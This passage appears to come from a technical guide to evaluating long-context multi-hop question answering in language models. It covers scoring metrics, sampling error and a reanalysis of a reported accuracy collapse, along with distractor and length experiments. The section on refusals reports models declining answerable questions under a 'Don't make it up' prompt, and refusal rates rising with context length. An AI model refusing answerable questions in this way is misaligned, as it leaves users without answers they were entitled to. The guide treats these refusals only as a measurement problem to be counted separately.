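For the judge that rejects everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends a chance-corrected figure as the headline measure of a judge's reliability. Yen and colleagues report kappas of 0.91 and 0.76 for the two halves of their summary score. The human check should include answers from long inputs, because they may differ in form from the short-input answers on which the judge looked reliable.

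For short answers, a tester can reduce the number of judge calls by running exact match first and sending only the failures to a judge. Ho and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same scores as judging every answer. Saving the raw outputs also lets a tester rescore an old run without calling the model again.

### When answers get wordier

A correct answer of *n* words that contains all *k* words of the reference has an F1 of 2*k* / (*k* + *n*). If the reference is "Port Kelby", the answer "Port Kelby" scores 1 and "She grew up in Port Kelby" scores 4/8, or 0.5. A model that switches from the short form to the sentence as the input grows will appear to lose half its accuracy.

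Wan and colleagues used F1 as their only metric and treated it as a stand-in for accuracy. With a two-word reference, a correct answer scores as low as 0.09 only if it is about 42 words long, so slightly wordier answers could not have produced the four-hop collapse. A scorer could produce a score that low if it missed the final answer and compared the whole chain of thought with the reference. Reading some of the long-input outputs could show whether this happened.

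Stray word matches can also inflate F1. *LV-Eval* (2024), a long-input benchmark, tested a model with a 32K window on inputs of 256K tokens. The window held only an eighth of each input, so the model's score should not have been much above 12.5%. Its F1 was 26.43% because its wrong answers shared uninformative words with the references. *LV-Eval* replaced plain F1 with a score that first requires the answer's keywords and ignores a list of common words.

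The tester can detect a wording effect by recording the median answer length at each input length and scoring the same outputs with both F1 and containment. Extra words around a correct answer lower F1 but can't lower containment. If F1 falls while containment stays level, the cause is probably wording, but if both fall, something else has changed.

### When the model refuses to answer

A model may reply that the text doesn't mention the answer, even though it does. That reply scores at or near 0 on every metric here, just as naming the wrong town does. But the two failures need different fixes, and the prompt may have caused the refusal.

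In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the effect of such a prompt. They inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. They tested ten input lengths, up to each model's maximum, and placed the facts at ten depths. Some questions asked for a stated fact, and others required an inference from one or more facts. They gave each model every input with two different prompts. The second added an instruction to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, and ended "Don't make it up."

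For ChatGPT-5-mini at its full 272,000 tokens, the added instruction lowered accuracy on stated facts from 89% to 72% and on inferences from 88% to 68%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the loss to refusals and call it a "safety tax". Averaged over all lengths, accuracy on stated facts fell much less, from 96.4% to 90.3%, so the instruction made this model's accuracy drop faster as the context grew. Accuracy for the other three models (Gemini-2.5-flash, Claude-4.5-haiku and Deepseek-v3.2-chat) changed by at most two points at full length. A tester can't assume from these results whether the instruction would lower another model's accuracy.

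The same experiment included questions whose answers were not in the text. On these, ChatGPT-5-mini's score at full length rose from 73% to 90% with the stricter prompt. That gain is hard to interpret because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

Refusals can also increase with context length for other reasons. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku refused none of a set of false-premise questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% of them at 128,000. Those questions had no straightforward answer, so the figures don't apply to answerable multi-hop questions, but they show how much refusal rates can change with length.

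The remedy is to count refusals separately and report the shares of right, wrong and refused answers at each context length. Searching the answers for the refusal phrase given in the prompt will catch many refusals. For those worded differently, *AbstentionBench* (2025) provides a prompt that has a judge model identify replies such as "I don't know" or "I can't say". If refusals account for much of the drop, running the same questions without the anti-hallucination instruction will show how much of the drop that instruction caused.

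### When the output limit cuts the answer off

If a model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, there is no answer to score. Verma changed only this limit for Qwen3-8B on the maths problems:

| Output limit (tokens) | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With the model's thinking mode on, an output limit of 256 tokens left room only for reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. A limit that suits one prompt or mode may be far too low for another. *LongBench Pro* (2026) found that some thinking models often wrote more than 8,000 tokens, and raised the limit to 32,000.

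This can look like an effect of input length. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right on 14 of 30 inputs with thinking and 22 of 30 without. Twelve of the thinking outputs had hit the 4,096-token limit that Wan and colleagues also set, so the lower score may not mean that reasoning hurt. If none of those 12 contained an answer, the model was right on 14 of the 18 inputs it finished with thinking.

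It is fairer to raise the output limit and rerun the unfinished cases than to drop them, since the model may have run out of space on the hardest inputs. Verma advises increasing the limit on a separate set of questions until almost no output reaches it and the score stops rising. The tester should then publish the limit, the spread of actual output lengths, the conditions that make the model stop and the share of outputs that reached the limit. In a length test, that share should appear next to every score on the curve.

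Longer inputs can lead to shorter outputs. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models given extra context wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same maths problems, and most also scored lower. If a model answers multi-hop questions worse because it reasons less, the loss is real and no scoring rule should remove it. The log of output lengths helps to distinguish this case from one where the output was cut off.

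### Sampling error

For right-or-wrong scores, the usual 95% margin around an accuracy of *p* on *n* questions is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Near an accuracy of 0.5, the margin is about ±5.7 points with 300 questions and ±6.9 with 200. It shrinks towards either end of the scale, to about ±3.2 points for an accuracy of 0.09 on 300 questions. The margin for average F1 is no larger than this formula gives, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than scores that are all 0 or 1 with the same average. Wan and colleagues used 300 questions for each length and number of hops, so the random choice of questions can't explain the four-hop collapse.

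The formula fails when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. For 0 right out of 300, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, puts the upper end at about 1.3%. Shan and colleagues use it for their samples of 30, where the intervals are wide. A score of 14 right out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 30% to 64%, and 22 out of 30 with 56% to 86%.

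Asking the same questions at every length makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose accuracy on 300 questions falls from 80% at 1,000 tokens to 75% at 8,000. If the two lengths used different questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±6.7 points, and the decline could be chance. If they used the same questions, the tester can count the answers that changed. If 20 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the margin is only about ±3.2 points, so the decline is probably real.

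All of these margins assume that the questions are independent. If 300 questions come from ten templates and the model does poorly on two of them, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Reducing a curve to one number

It is safest to publish the score at every length, but comparing several models usually requires a single number for each. Common ways of summarizing the scores across lengths can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

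The absolute drop is the short-input score minus the long-input score. In the four-hop experiment, the drop is 0.89 with chain-of-thought and 0.26 with direct prompting, so by this measure longer input hurt chain-of-thought more.

The share retained is the long-input score divided by the evidence-only score. Wan and colleagues did not run an evidence-only baseline, so the 500-token score stands in for it. Chain-of-thought kept 9% of its score and direct prompting kept 0%, which reverses their order. The share retained is better for comparing models that start at different levels, but it is unstable when the starting score is low, because a few lucky answers can change it a lot. As before, any no-context score should be subtracted from both scores before dividing.

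*100-LongBench* (2025) uses a similar measure, the relative change from a model's "base ability", which is its average score at lengths such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. That baseline would use contexts that are too long for the four-hop questions, because Qwen3-14B with chain-of-thought had already fallen to 0.49 on them at 4,000 tokens.

A third summary is the effective length, which is what Hsieh and colleagues call the longest tested length at which the score stays above a threshold. On two tasks that required finding the most frequent words in a long text, they gave Phi3-medium an effective length of 16K and GLM4 8K. At 128K, however, GLM4 scored higher, 49.7 against 43.8. The result also depends on the threshold, since lowering it to 80 would have raised Phi3-medium's effective length to 32K and left GLM4's at 8K. Verma recommends reporting the range in which the score crosses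 the threshold. For Phi3-medium with the original threshold, that is "between 16K and 32K", since nobody tested the lengths in between.

*ATLAS* (2026) instead uses the area under the whole curve, scaled so that a perfect score at every length gives the maximum. This uses every data point and needs no threshold, but it can't distinguish a collapse from a constant middling score. A model that scores 0.5 at every length has the same area as one that scores 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second.

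## The measured collapse between 500 and 10,000 tokens

The fall from 0.98 to 0.09 is the difference between two cells in a grid of 24. Wan and colleagues, who published the experiment at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested questions of one to four hops at six input lengths: 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. They used 300 questions per cell, or 7,200 in all. The other cells show where the fall begins and how strongly it depends on the number of hops.

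### The questions and the inputs

Wan and colleagues wrote a program to generate the questions because existing datasets gave them too little control over difficulty. The program cycles through templates, filling in the names of fictitious people and companies, until it has 300 chains of linked facts. Each template includes a question for each depth from one to four hops.

The four questions on a chain start from the same item and stop after one, two, three or four hops. For the Tarrow Bridge, the first three would be which company built it, who founded that company and where the founder grew up. Each input contains only the facts its question requires, with one evidence sentence per hop. The program uses the same 300 chains at every length.

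The program makes similar distractors by replacing names in an evidence sentence with others of the same type. It shuffles the distractors, spreads them around the evidence, and adds irrelevant paragraphs written by a language model until the input reaches its target length.

The evidence sentences are evenly spaced but out of logical order. In a four-hop input, they appear one fifth, two fifths, three fifths and four fifths of the way through, in the order second, fourth, third, first. A reader following the chain through 10,000 tokens would start around token 8,000, go back to 2,000, forward to 6,000 and back to 4,000. Wan and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a model could not answer by reading straight through.

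They ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B through the developer's hosted API. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to a low 0.2, limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, and scored the answers with F1.

### Qwen3-14B's scores

| Hops and prompt | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, direct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
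| 1, chain-of-thought | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2, direct | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 2, chain-of-thought | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3, direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3, chain-of-thought | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 4, direct | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4, chain-of-thought | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

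With chain-of-thought, the score first falls below 0.90 at 8,000 tokens for two hops, 4,000 for three and 2,000 for four. Each extra hop roughly halves that length, but these points are approximate because the tested lengths mostly double from one to the next.

The longest context tested is 10,000 tokens, and nothing special happens there. The four-hop score drops by 0.18 between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, by 0.28 between 2,000 and 4,000, by 0.32 between 4,000 and 8,000, and by only 0.08 between 8,000 and 10,000. More than half of the total drop has occurred by 4,000 tokens, and about nine tenths by 8,000. Per thousand tokens added, the score falls fastest between 1,000 and 2,000.

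The average therefore falls gradually over about three doublings of length. Individual questions could still have sharp thresholds, because the average would also fall gradually if each question flipped from right to wrong at a different length. The same chains appear at every length, so a tester could check the raw outputs for such thresholds by counting how many questions stay wrong at every greater length once the model has missed them.

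With direct prompting, the two-hop score falls by 0.60, from 0.78 to 0.18, while the one-hop score falls by only 0.09. Four-hop questions are less informative here because their scores start too low to fall far.

### The smaller model and the other prompts

Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, with the losses generally starting earlier. Its chain-of-thought scores were:

| Hops | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
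|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-14B's extra size helped most on two-hop questions, where it scored 0.76 at 10,000 tokens, compared with 0.47 for the smaller model. On four-hop questions, it led by 0.11 at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens but had no lead by 10,000. With direct prompting, Qwen3-8B started at 0.12 on four-hop questions and also ended at 0.00.

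Wan and colleagues tried five other ways of prompting, which they also class as single-pass. ReAct asks the model to alternate between reasoning and actions, Plan-and-Solve to write a plan first, and Self-Ask to pose and answer its own follow-up questions. Self-Refine has the model criticize and revise its answer once. Self-Consistency collects five chain-of-thought answers and takes the most common. (The last two involve more than one call, but no call is limited to a single hop.)

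None of these prompts prevented the collapse. Qwen3-14B's four-hop scores fell from between 0.90 and 0.99 at 500 tokens to between 0.06 and 0.21 at 10,000 tokens. Self-Ask kept the most accuracy, although it was weaker than plain chain-of-thought on short two-hop and three-hop questions. Some of the prompts also introduced losses of their own. With ReAct, the one-hop score fell from 1.00 at 500 tokens to 0.59 at 10,000, where plain chain-of-thought still scored 0.96.

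At 4,000 tokens, plain chain-of-thought scored 0.49 on four-hop questions, and Self-Consistency, which votes over several sampled answers, raised this only to 0.54. If the model had a 49% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, and its wrong answers never agreed with each other, the right answer would win the vote about 80% of the time. Bad luck in sampling a single answer therefore accounts for little of the loss, and the model probably tends to miss the same questions repeatedly or settle on the same wrong name.

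### Can small errors multiply into a collapse?

If small errors simply multiplied, each score would be close to the one-hop score at the same length, raised to the power of the number of hops. For four hops at 10,000 tokens that estimate is 0.85, but Qwen3-14B scored 0.09. The table extends the calculation to other chain-of-thought scores, treating F1 as the share of questions answered correctly:

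| Hops | Estimate at 4,000 | Measured | Estimate at 10,000 | Measured | Per-hop rate needed at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The estimate is about right for two hops at 4,000 tokens and too high elsewhere in the table. The last column gives the success rate per hop that would produce the measured score. At 10,000 tokens, each hop appears to become harder as the chain gets longer. If one fixed rate explained those results, the column would show 0.96 in every row.

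The estimate makes two assumptions. The first is that the hops are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. This is surely false to some degree, but dependence between hops can't account for the gap. If errors cluster on the same difficult questions, fewer questions are affected and the score is above 0.85. In the worst case, each hop fails on a different 4% of the questions, and the score is still 0.84.

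The false assumption must therefore be the second one, that each hop in a four-hop input is as easy as a one-hop question of the same length. To model compounding, Wan and colleagues multiply the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. That product is always valid, but those probabilities need not equal the one-hop score.

For Qwen3-8B, the one-hop score of 0.87 gives an estimate of 0.57, but the measured score was again 0.09. With direct prompting, the estimate fails even on short inputs: Qwen3-14B scored 1.00 on one-hop questions at 500 tokens but only 0.26 on four-hop questions. The lack of written reasoning could explain that gap, since the inputs were too short for length to be the cause.

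### What else changes with length and hops

Across a row of the grid, the questions, the answers and the order of the evidence stay the same. But the program calculates the number of similar distractors from the target length, so a 10,000-token input has more wrong names as well as more text. The gaps between the evidence sentences also grow, from about 100 tokens in the shortest four-hop inputs to 2,000 in the longest.

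More distractors may also make some questions ambiguous. Wan and colleagues illustrate the method with real names, asking which film someone adapted from the book written by Frank Herbert. The evidence includes the sentence that Herbert wrote *Dune*, and one of their sample distractors is that he wrote *Dune Messiah*, which is also true. If another distractor gave a film of *Dune Messiah*, the question would have two correct answers. How often this happens in the benchmark is unknown, but the four-hop inputs at 10,000 tokens would be worth checking because they have the most distractors.

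Down a column, the length stays the same but the number of distractors rises with the number of hops. The program multiplies the number for one hop by

1 + 0.6 × (hops − 1)

and rounds down, which gives factors of 1.6 for two hops, 2.2 for three and 2.8 for four. If a one-hop input had 50 distractors, the four-hop input of the same length would have 140, with less padding to make room for them. Per hop, the number actually falls, from 50 to 35. Neither the total nor the number per hop stays constant. (The written description of the method differs slightly: it has a set number of distractors for each evidence sentence, which would make the total four times as large at four hops.)

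Other benchmarks have the same feature. *CRiT-QA* (2026) gives each question as many distractor chains as it has hops, and says that four-hop questions are harder partly for this reason. GPT-4o's F1 there fell from 52.8 out of 100 on two-hop questions to 36.5 on four-hop ones, but part of that drop may come from the two additional distractor chains.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave every question 16 decoy chains, regardless of its number of hops. They used invented names in the facts and had models answer without written reasoning. Kimi, the best of the three models they plotted, correctly answered 99% of three-hop questions, 81% of four-hop questions and 29% of six-hop questions. Longer chains therefore lower accuracy even when the number of competing chains stays fixed, at least when the model answers directly. However, six-hop questions also come with more sentences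 than three-hop ones, because their decoy chains are longer too. Kimi's four-hop result also suggests that Qwen3-14B's score of 0.26 on short four-hop inputs is a poor guide to what other models can do with direct prompting.

The position of the fact that starts the chain also changes down each column. It is halfway through a one-hop input, but two thirds, three quarters and four fifths of the way through the inputs with longer chains. In every multi-hop input, it comes after all the other evidence. A one-hop question has no order to untangle, so the first entry in each column is for a different kind of task from the rest.

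The four questions on a chain also stop at different points, so one may ask for a company and the next for a person, and some kinds of name may be easier to confuse than others. The one-hop questions cover only the first fact in each chain, so nobody measured how well the models find the second, third or fourth fact alone. The estimate of 0.85 assumes they would find each of them 96% of the time.

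The published results contain no run without distractors, so they leave the question about distractors open. Wan and colleagues write in an appendix that removing distractors almost eliminates the effect of extra hops, but the figures they cite come from a condition labelled "w/o D.", which their results table defines as InfoQA, their multi-call method, without its step of splitting up the question. That condition still had distractors. The effect of hops is small there mainly because the one-hop score is also poor. At 10,000 tokens, the score is 0.28 for one hop and 0.23 for four.

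### Thinking mode and the output limit

Wan and colleagues don't report whether Qwen3's thinking mode was on. They left the API's remaining settings at their defaults, but two documentation pages give different defaults for this mode. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, from December 2025, lists it as on by default for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, while Qwen's *Thinking* lists it as off by default for the Qwen3 models. The instructions in KaiyangWan's public code repository, *InfoQA*, give the temperature and the output limit but not the mode.

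The scores are better evidence. At 500 tokens, Qwen3-14B scored 0.26 with direct prompting and 0.98 with chain-of-thought. If it had been thinking before its direct answers, the two scores should have been much closer. Thinking was almost certainly off in the direct-prompting runs, and probably in the others, since the paper describes the same settings for all methods. The collapse was therefore most likely measured on Qwen3 with thinking off and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The same model with thinking on could produce a different curve.

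There is also no report of how often outputs reached the 4,096-token limit. This would have been easy to count because, according to Alibaba Cloud, the API marks any response that stops at the limit with the finish reason "length". The limit doesn't apply to text from the thinking mode, but with thinking off, the written reasoning is part of the response and counts towards the limit. Following four facts takes a few sentences, so a model would have to ramble or repeat itself to use 4,096 tokens. Cut-off answers are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of a fall to 0.09, but they could account for some of it. The limit could have been twice as high, since the hosted Qwen3-14B allows outputs of up to 8,192 tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3-14b*.

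Alibaba Cloud now also lists a default presence penalty of 1.5 for Qwen3 with thinking off, which makes the model less likely to reuse any token it has already written. A chain-of-thought answer usually repeats a name from the reasoning, so the penalty works slightly against the right answer. If the same default applied when Wan and colleagues ran their experiment, it did little harm at 500 tokens, where the score was 0.98. It might have mattered more on long inputs if the model gave two names similar probabilities. Anyone repeating the experiment should set the penalty to zero and turn thinking on or off explicitly.

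### Runs that would separate the causes

Adding a few runs to the grid would separate most of these factors. Each run below uses the existing four-hop chains with chain-of-thought, and all but the first are at 10,000 tokens.

| Extra run | Calls | Factor it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, then the question with only its evidence | 600 | Guessing, and accuracy without added text |
| Only the distractors from the 500-token input, with padding for the rest | 300 | Length |
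| A separate one-hop question about each of the four facts, in the existing four-hop input | 1,200 | Difficulty of each hop |
| Two-hop and three-hop questions that end at the four-hop answer, in the same input | 600 | Number of hops |
| Evidence in logical order, at the same four positions | 300 | Order |
| Evidence sentences side by side in the middle, in the original order | 300 | Gaps between facts |

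This comes to 3,300 calls for each model, less than half the number of questions in the original grid. Repeating the last five rows at 4,000 tokens would bring the total to 6,000. Qwen3-14B scored 0.49 at 4,000 tokens, which leaves room for a change to raise or lower the score. At 10,000 tokens, the score is already so low that a harmful change would barely show.

The second row is the easiest way to test whether length alone can cause the collapse. A score near 0.98 would mean that 9,500 tokens of irrelevant text do little harm and that the added distractors are necessary for the collapse. A score near 0.09 would mean that the collapse happens even without them. A score in between would mean that both length and distractors contribute, and a further run with all the distractors and no padding would help to separate their effects.

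The third row tests the compounding estimate directly, because its length, distractors and placement are identical to those of the four-hop question. If the model finds each of the four facts about 96% of the time, the facts are easy to find individually and the difficulty is in linking them. If it finds each one only about 55% of the time, the product of the four rates is already close to 0.09, and the one-hop questions in the original grid were too easy to serve as a comparison.

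## Testing whether length or distracting text does the damage

Wan and colleagues didn't test their four-hop questions with padding alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the collapse came from length and how much from similar distractors. Other researchers have separated the two causes, mostly on simpler questions, by adding text that can't mislead the model or by keeping the length fixed and changing what the text contains.

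### Adding length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems that models can often solve and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the evidence and the question. They used four tasks:

- **VarSum:** the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.
- **GSM8K:** school maths problems, with the worked steps supplied as evidence.
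- **MMLU:** multiple-choice exam questions, with the filler between the question and its four options.
- **HumanEval:** short programming problems.

The first step was to check whether the models could still find the evidence. In a separate run, each model had to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure. With 7,500 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 92% of the VarSum problems perfectly but solved only 37%, down from 96% without filler. Mistral-7B copied 98% and solved 24%, down from 68%. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 63% to 42%, although it still copied more than 95% of those problems exactly.

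Copying a block of text is easier than picking three variables out of it, so some of the VarSum errors could still be lookup errors. But the check rules out the simplest explanation, that the models had lost access to the evidence.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting by replacing the essays with whitespace. In another run, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed at their original distance from each other. Finally, they moved the whitespace to the front, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy at 7,500 tokens, in percentage points, for Llama and then Mistral.

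| Filler | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | −59 / −44 | −5 / −27 | −21 / −14 | −20 / −18 |
| Whitespace | −8 / −4 | −5 / −12 | −16 / −9 | −12 / −5 |
| Masked tokens | −35 / −11 | −3 / −5 | −16 / −8 | −22 / −9 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | −8 / −4 | −6 / −8 | −12 / −6 | −8 / −7 |

Every cell shows a loss, which supports the claim that length can hurt accuracy even without distracting text. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the filler. On VarSum, Llama lost 8 points with whitespace and 59 with essays, so most of the loss with essays came from their words. On MMLU, whitespace alone accounted for 16 of the 21 points lost. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points between rows may be noise.

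They also tested three commercial models with whitespace, with mixed results. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every VarSum problem right at every length. GPT-4o lost 7 to 9 points on the maths problems and at most 2 on MMLU. Gemini gained 6 to 9 points on the maths problems. On HumanEval, it lost 11 points at 7,500 tokens but only 2 at 30,000.

The results for Claude 3.5 (the paper's text calls it Claude 3.7) are harder to interpret. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 82% to 41% at 7,500 tokens and to 15% at 30,000. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so refusals or answers in the wrong format are a more likely cause than weaker reasoning. Its VarSum figures are also identical to its HumanEval figures, which is probably a copying error.

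None of these tasks is multi-hop question answering, and most of the models are from 2024. VarSum comes closest because it requires several facts, but the question names all three variables, so the model doesn't need one fact to find the next.

### Whitespace and masking have effects of their own

Thousands of consecutive blank tokens are an unusual input, as is a gap of 7,500 positions with nothing visible in it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether such gaps are a fair substitute for length. The task was to find one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in up to 32,000 tokens of text padded with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

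At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 99% of the questions correctly when the filler was visible, but only 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked. Length alone can't explain this drop, because it was the same in both cases. Liu attributes the drop to long positional gaps, which models never encounter in training.

The same thing happened on MMLU, though on a smaller scale. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

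| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace was the most harmful filler here, although Du and colleagues chose it as the least distracting. Their whitespace and masking results may therefore overstate how much ordinary padding harms accuracy. Liu repeated their masking experiment on MMLU with two other models and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the effect Du and colleagues measured is real. But no run with visible neutral text on MMLU went beyond 4,096 tokens, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

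Distance could plausibly matter even without distracting text. Most current models, including Qwen3, encode positions with RoPE, which rotates parts of a token's internal representation by angles that depend on how far apart two tokens are. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes how, as the context grows, it becomes harder for attention to keep favoring the right content while also telling nearby positions apart. The analysis covers a single attention head in a single layer, so it does not predict how much accuracy a whole model would lose at 10,000 tokens.

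### Reciting the evidence first

If length lowers accuracy, shortening the input after the model has found the evidence should help. Du and colleagues tried this with two calls to the model. In the first, the model copied out the relevant passages from the long context. In the second, it received only those passages and the question.

This raised Mistral's accuracy from 36% to 67% on maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays. They also tested GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, including its HotpotQA task, the closest they came to multi-hop questions. The largest gain there was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32K tokens, and the gain at 8K was 2.6 points.

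The second call shortens the context and removes the distractors at the same time, so the gain could come from either change or both. If the first call leaves out one of four linked facts, the second call can't recover it. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the open models because the models' failures to find the right passages made the method worse than answering directly.

### Changing the distractors at a fixed length

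Gao and colleagues instead kept the length fixed and varied the share of similar distractors from 0 to 100%. They repeated this at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. They used four models and four question sets: HotpotQA and three sets of mostly single-hop questions.

The similar distractors were the Wikipedia passages left from a keyword search for the question after a model removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the context was either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. Each combination had 200 questions. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA, in percent, when the repeated sentences filled the rest of the context.

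| Model | 8K, 0% similar | 8K, 10% | 8K, 100% | 128K, 0% similar | 128K, 10% | 128K, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5 | 74.5 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 68.5 | 35.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.5 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 |

Similar distractors lowered accuracy at both lengths, and the first 10% did much of the damage. To measure this, Gao and colleagues defined a drop ratio:

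drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every added distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on one of the single-hop sets at 128K, the reported ratio is 0.58, although the reported accuracies (68.0, 45.5 and 32.5) give 0.63. On HotpotQA at 8K, the ratio is between 0.48 and 0.62 for the three models in the table.

The passages have 100 to 150 tokens each, so a 10% share is about six passages at 8K tokens and about a hundred at 128K. The steep early loss at 128K therefore doesn't show that one or two bad passages can ruin an answer.

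The columns with no similar distractors also test length alone. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 88.5% at 4K and 90.0% at 128K, so 32 times as much repeated filler did not lower its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.5% to 70.0% over the same range, but most of that loss came after 64K. Random Wikipedia passages did more harm than the filler. At 8K, with no similar distractors, they lowered Llama's accuracy to 71.0% and Qwen3-Next's to 84.5%, so text can evidently do some harm even when it isn't about the question.

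Three other experiments with matched lengths found similar effects, though most were smaller. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) asked models to look up one record among 300, in about 20,000 tokens. With unrelated filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were always right. When all the records followed the same template, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Records about people with the same surname as the target reduced accuracy less than the shared template did.

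*MUDDLE* (2026) compared documents on the question's topic with random documents of the same length. For gpt-5-mini, random documents left accuracy close to its level without distractors, and documents on the topic lowered it further. The effect was small and varied between models.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used inputs of only about 1,500 tokens. Adding 19 similar snippets to the one with the answer lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.46 for the small model Phi-2. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less similar text raised F1 only to 0.52. Length or the number of snippets may have caused the rest of the loss, or the four remaining similar snippets may have done most of the harm. The design can't distinguish these explanations, but a steep early loss like the one on HotpotQA would fit the second.

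### Why the first similar distractors matter most

Gao and colleagues derive the steep early loss from the way attention weights add up. The model gives every token a score and then converts the scores into weights:

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The *margin* of a distractor is the evidence's score minus the distractor's score. A distractor token with margin *m* receives exp(−*m*) times as much weight as an evidence token. At a margin of 2 it receives about 14% as much, and at a margin of 6 about 0.2%.

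Suppose the evidence has *G* tokens and the surrounding text has *D*. A share *p* of the surrounding text consists of similar distractors with a small margin *s*, and the rest has a large margin *w*. Leaving out the few tokens of the question and instructions, the evidence's share of the total attention is:

A(p) = G / [G + (1 − p) × D × exp(−w) + p × D × exp(−s)]

Dividing the top and bottom by *G* gives:

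A(p) = 1 / [1 + (1 − p) × a + p × b]

where a = (D/G) × exp(−w) and b = (D/G) × exp(−s)

Here *a* is the competition the evidence would face if all the surrounding text were dissimilar, and *b* is the competition if all of it were similar. (Gao and colleagues leave *G* out of both terms, which doesn't change their ratio.) The ratio depends only on the gap between the margins:

b/a = exp(w − s)

In a very long context, *a* is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. The attention that remains, compared with a context without similar distractors, is then approximately:

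A(p) / A(0) ≈ 1 / [1 + p × (b/a − 1)]

With a gap of 4, b/a is exp(4), or about 54.6. If 10% of the distractors are similar, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 53.6 = 6.36, which leaves 16% of the original attention, a loss of about 84%.

| Share of similar distractors | Attention left on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

Going from 10% to 100% can remove only another 14% of the original attention, because there is so little left to lose.

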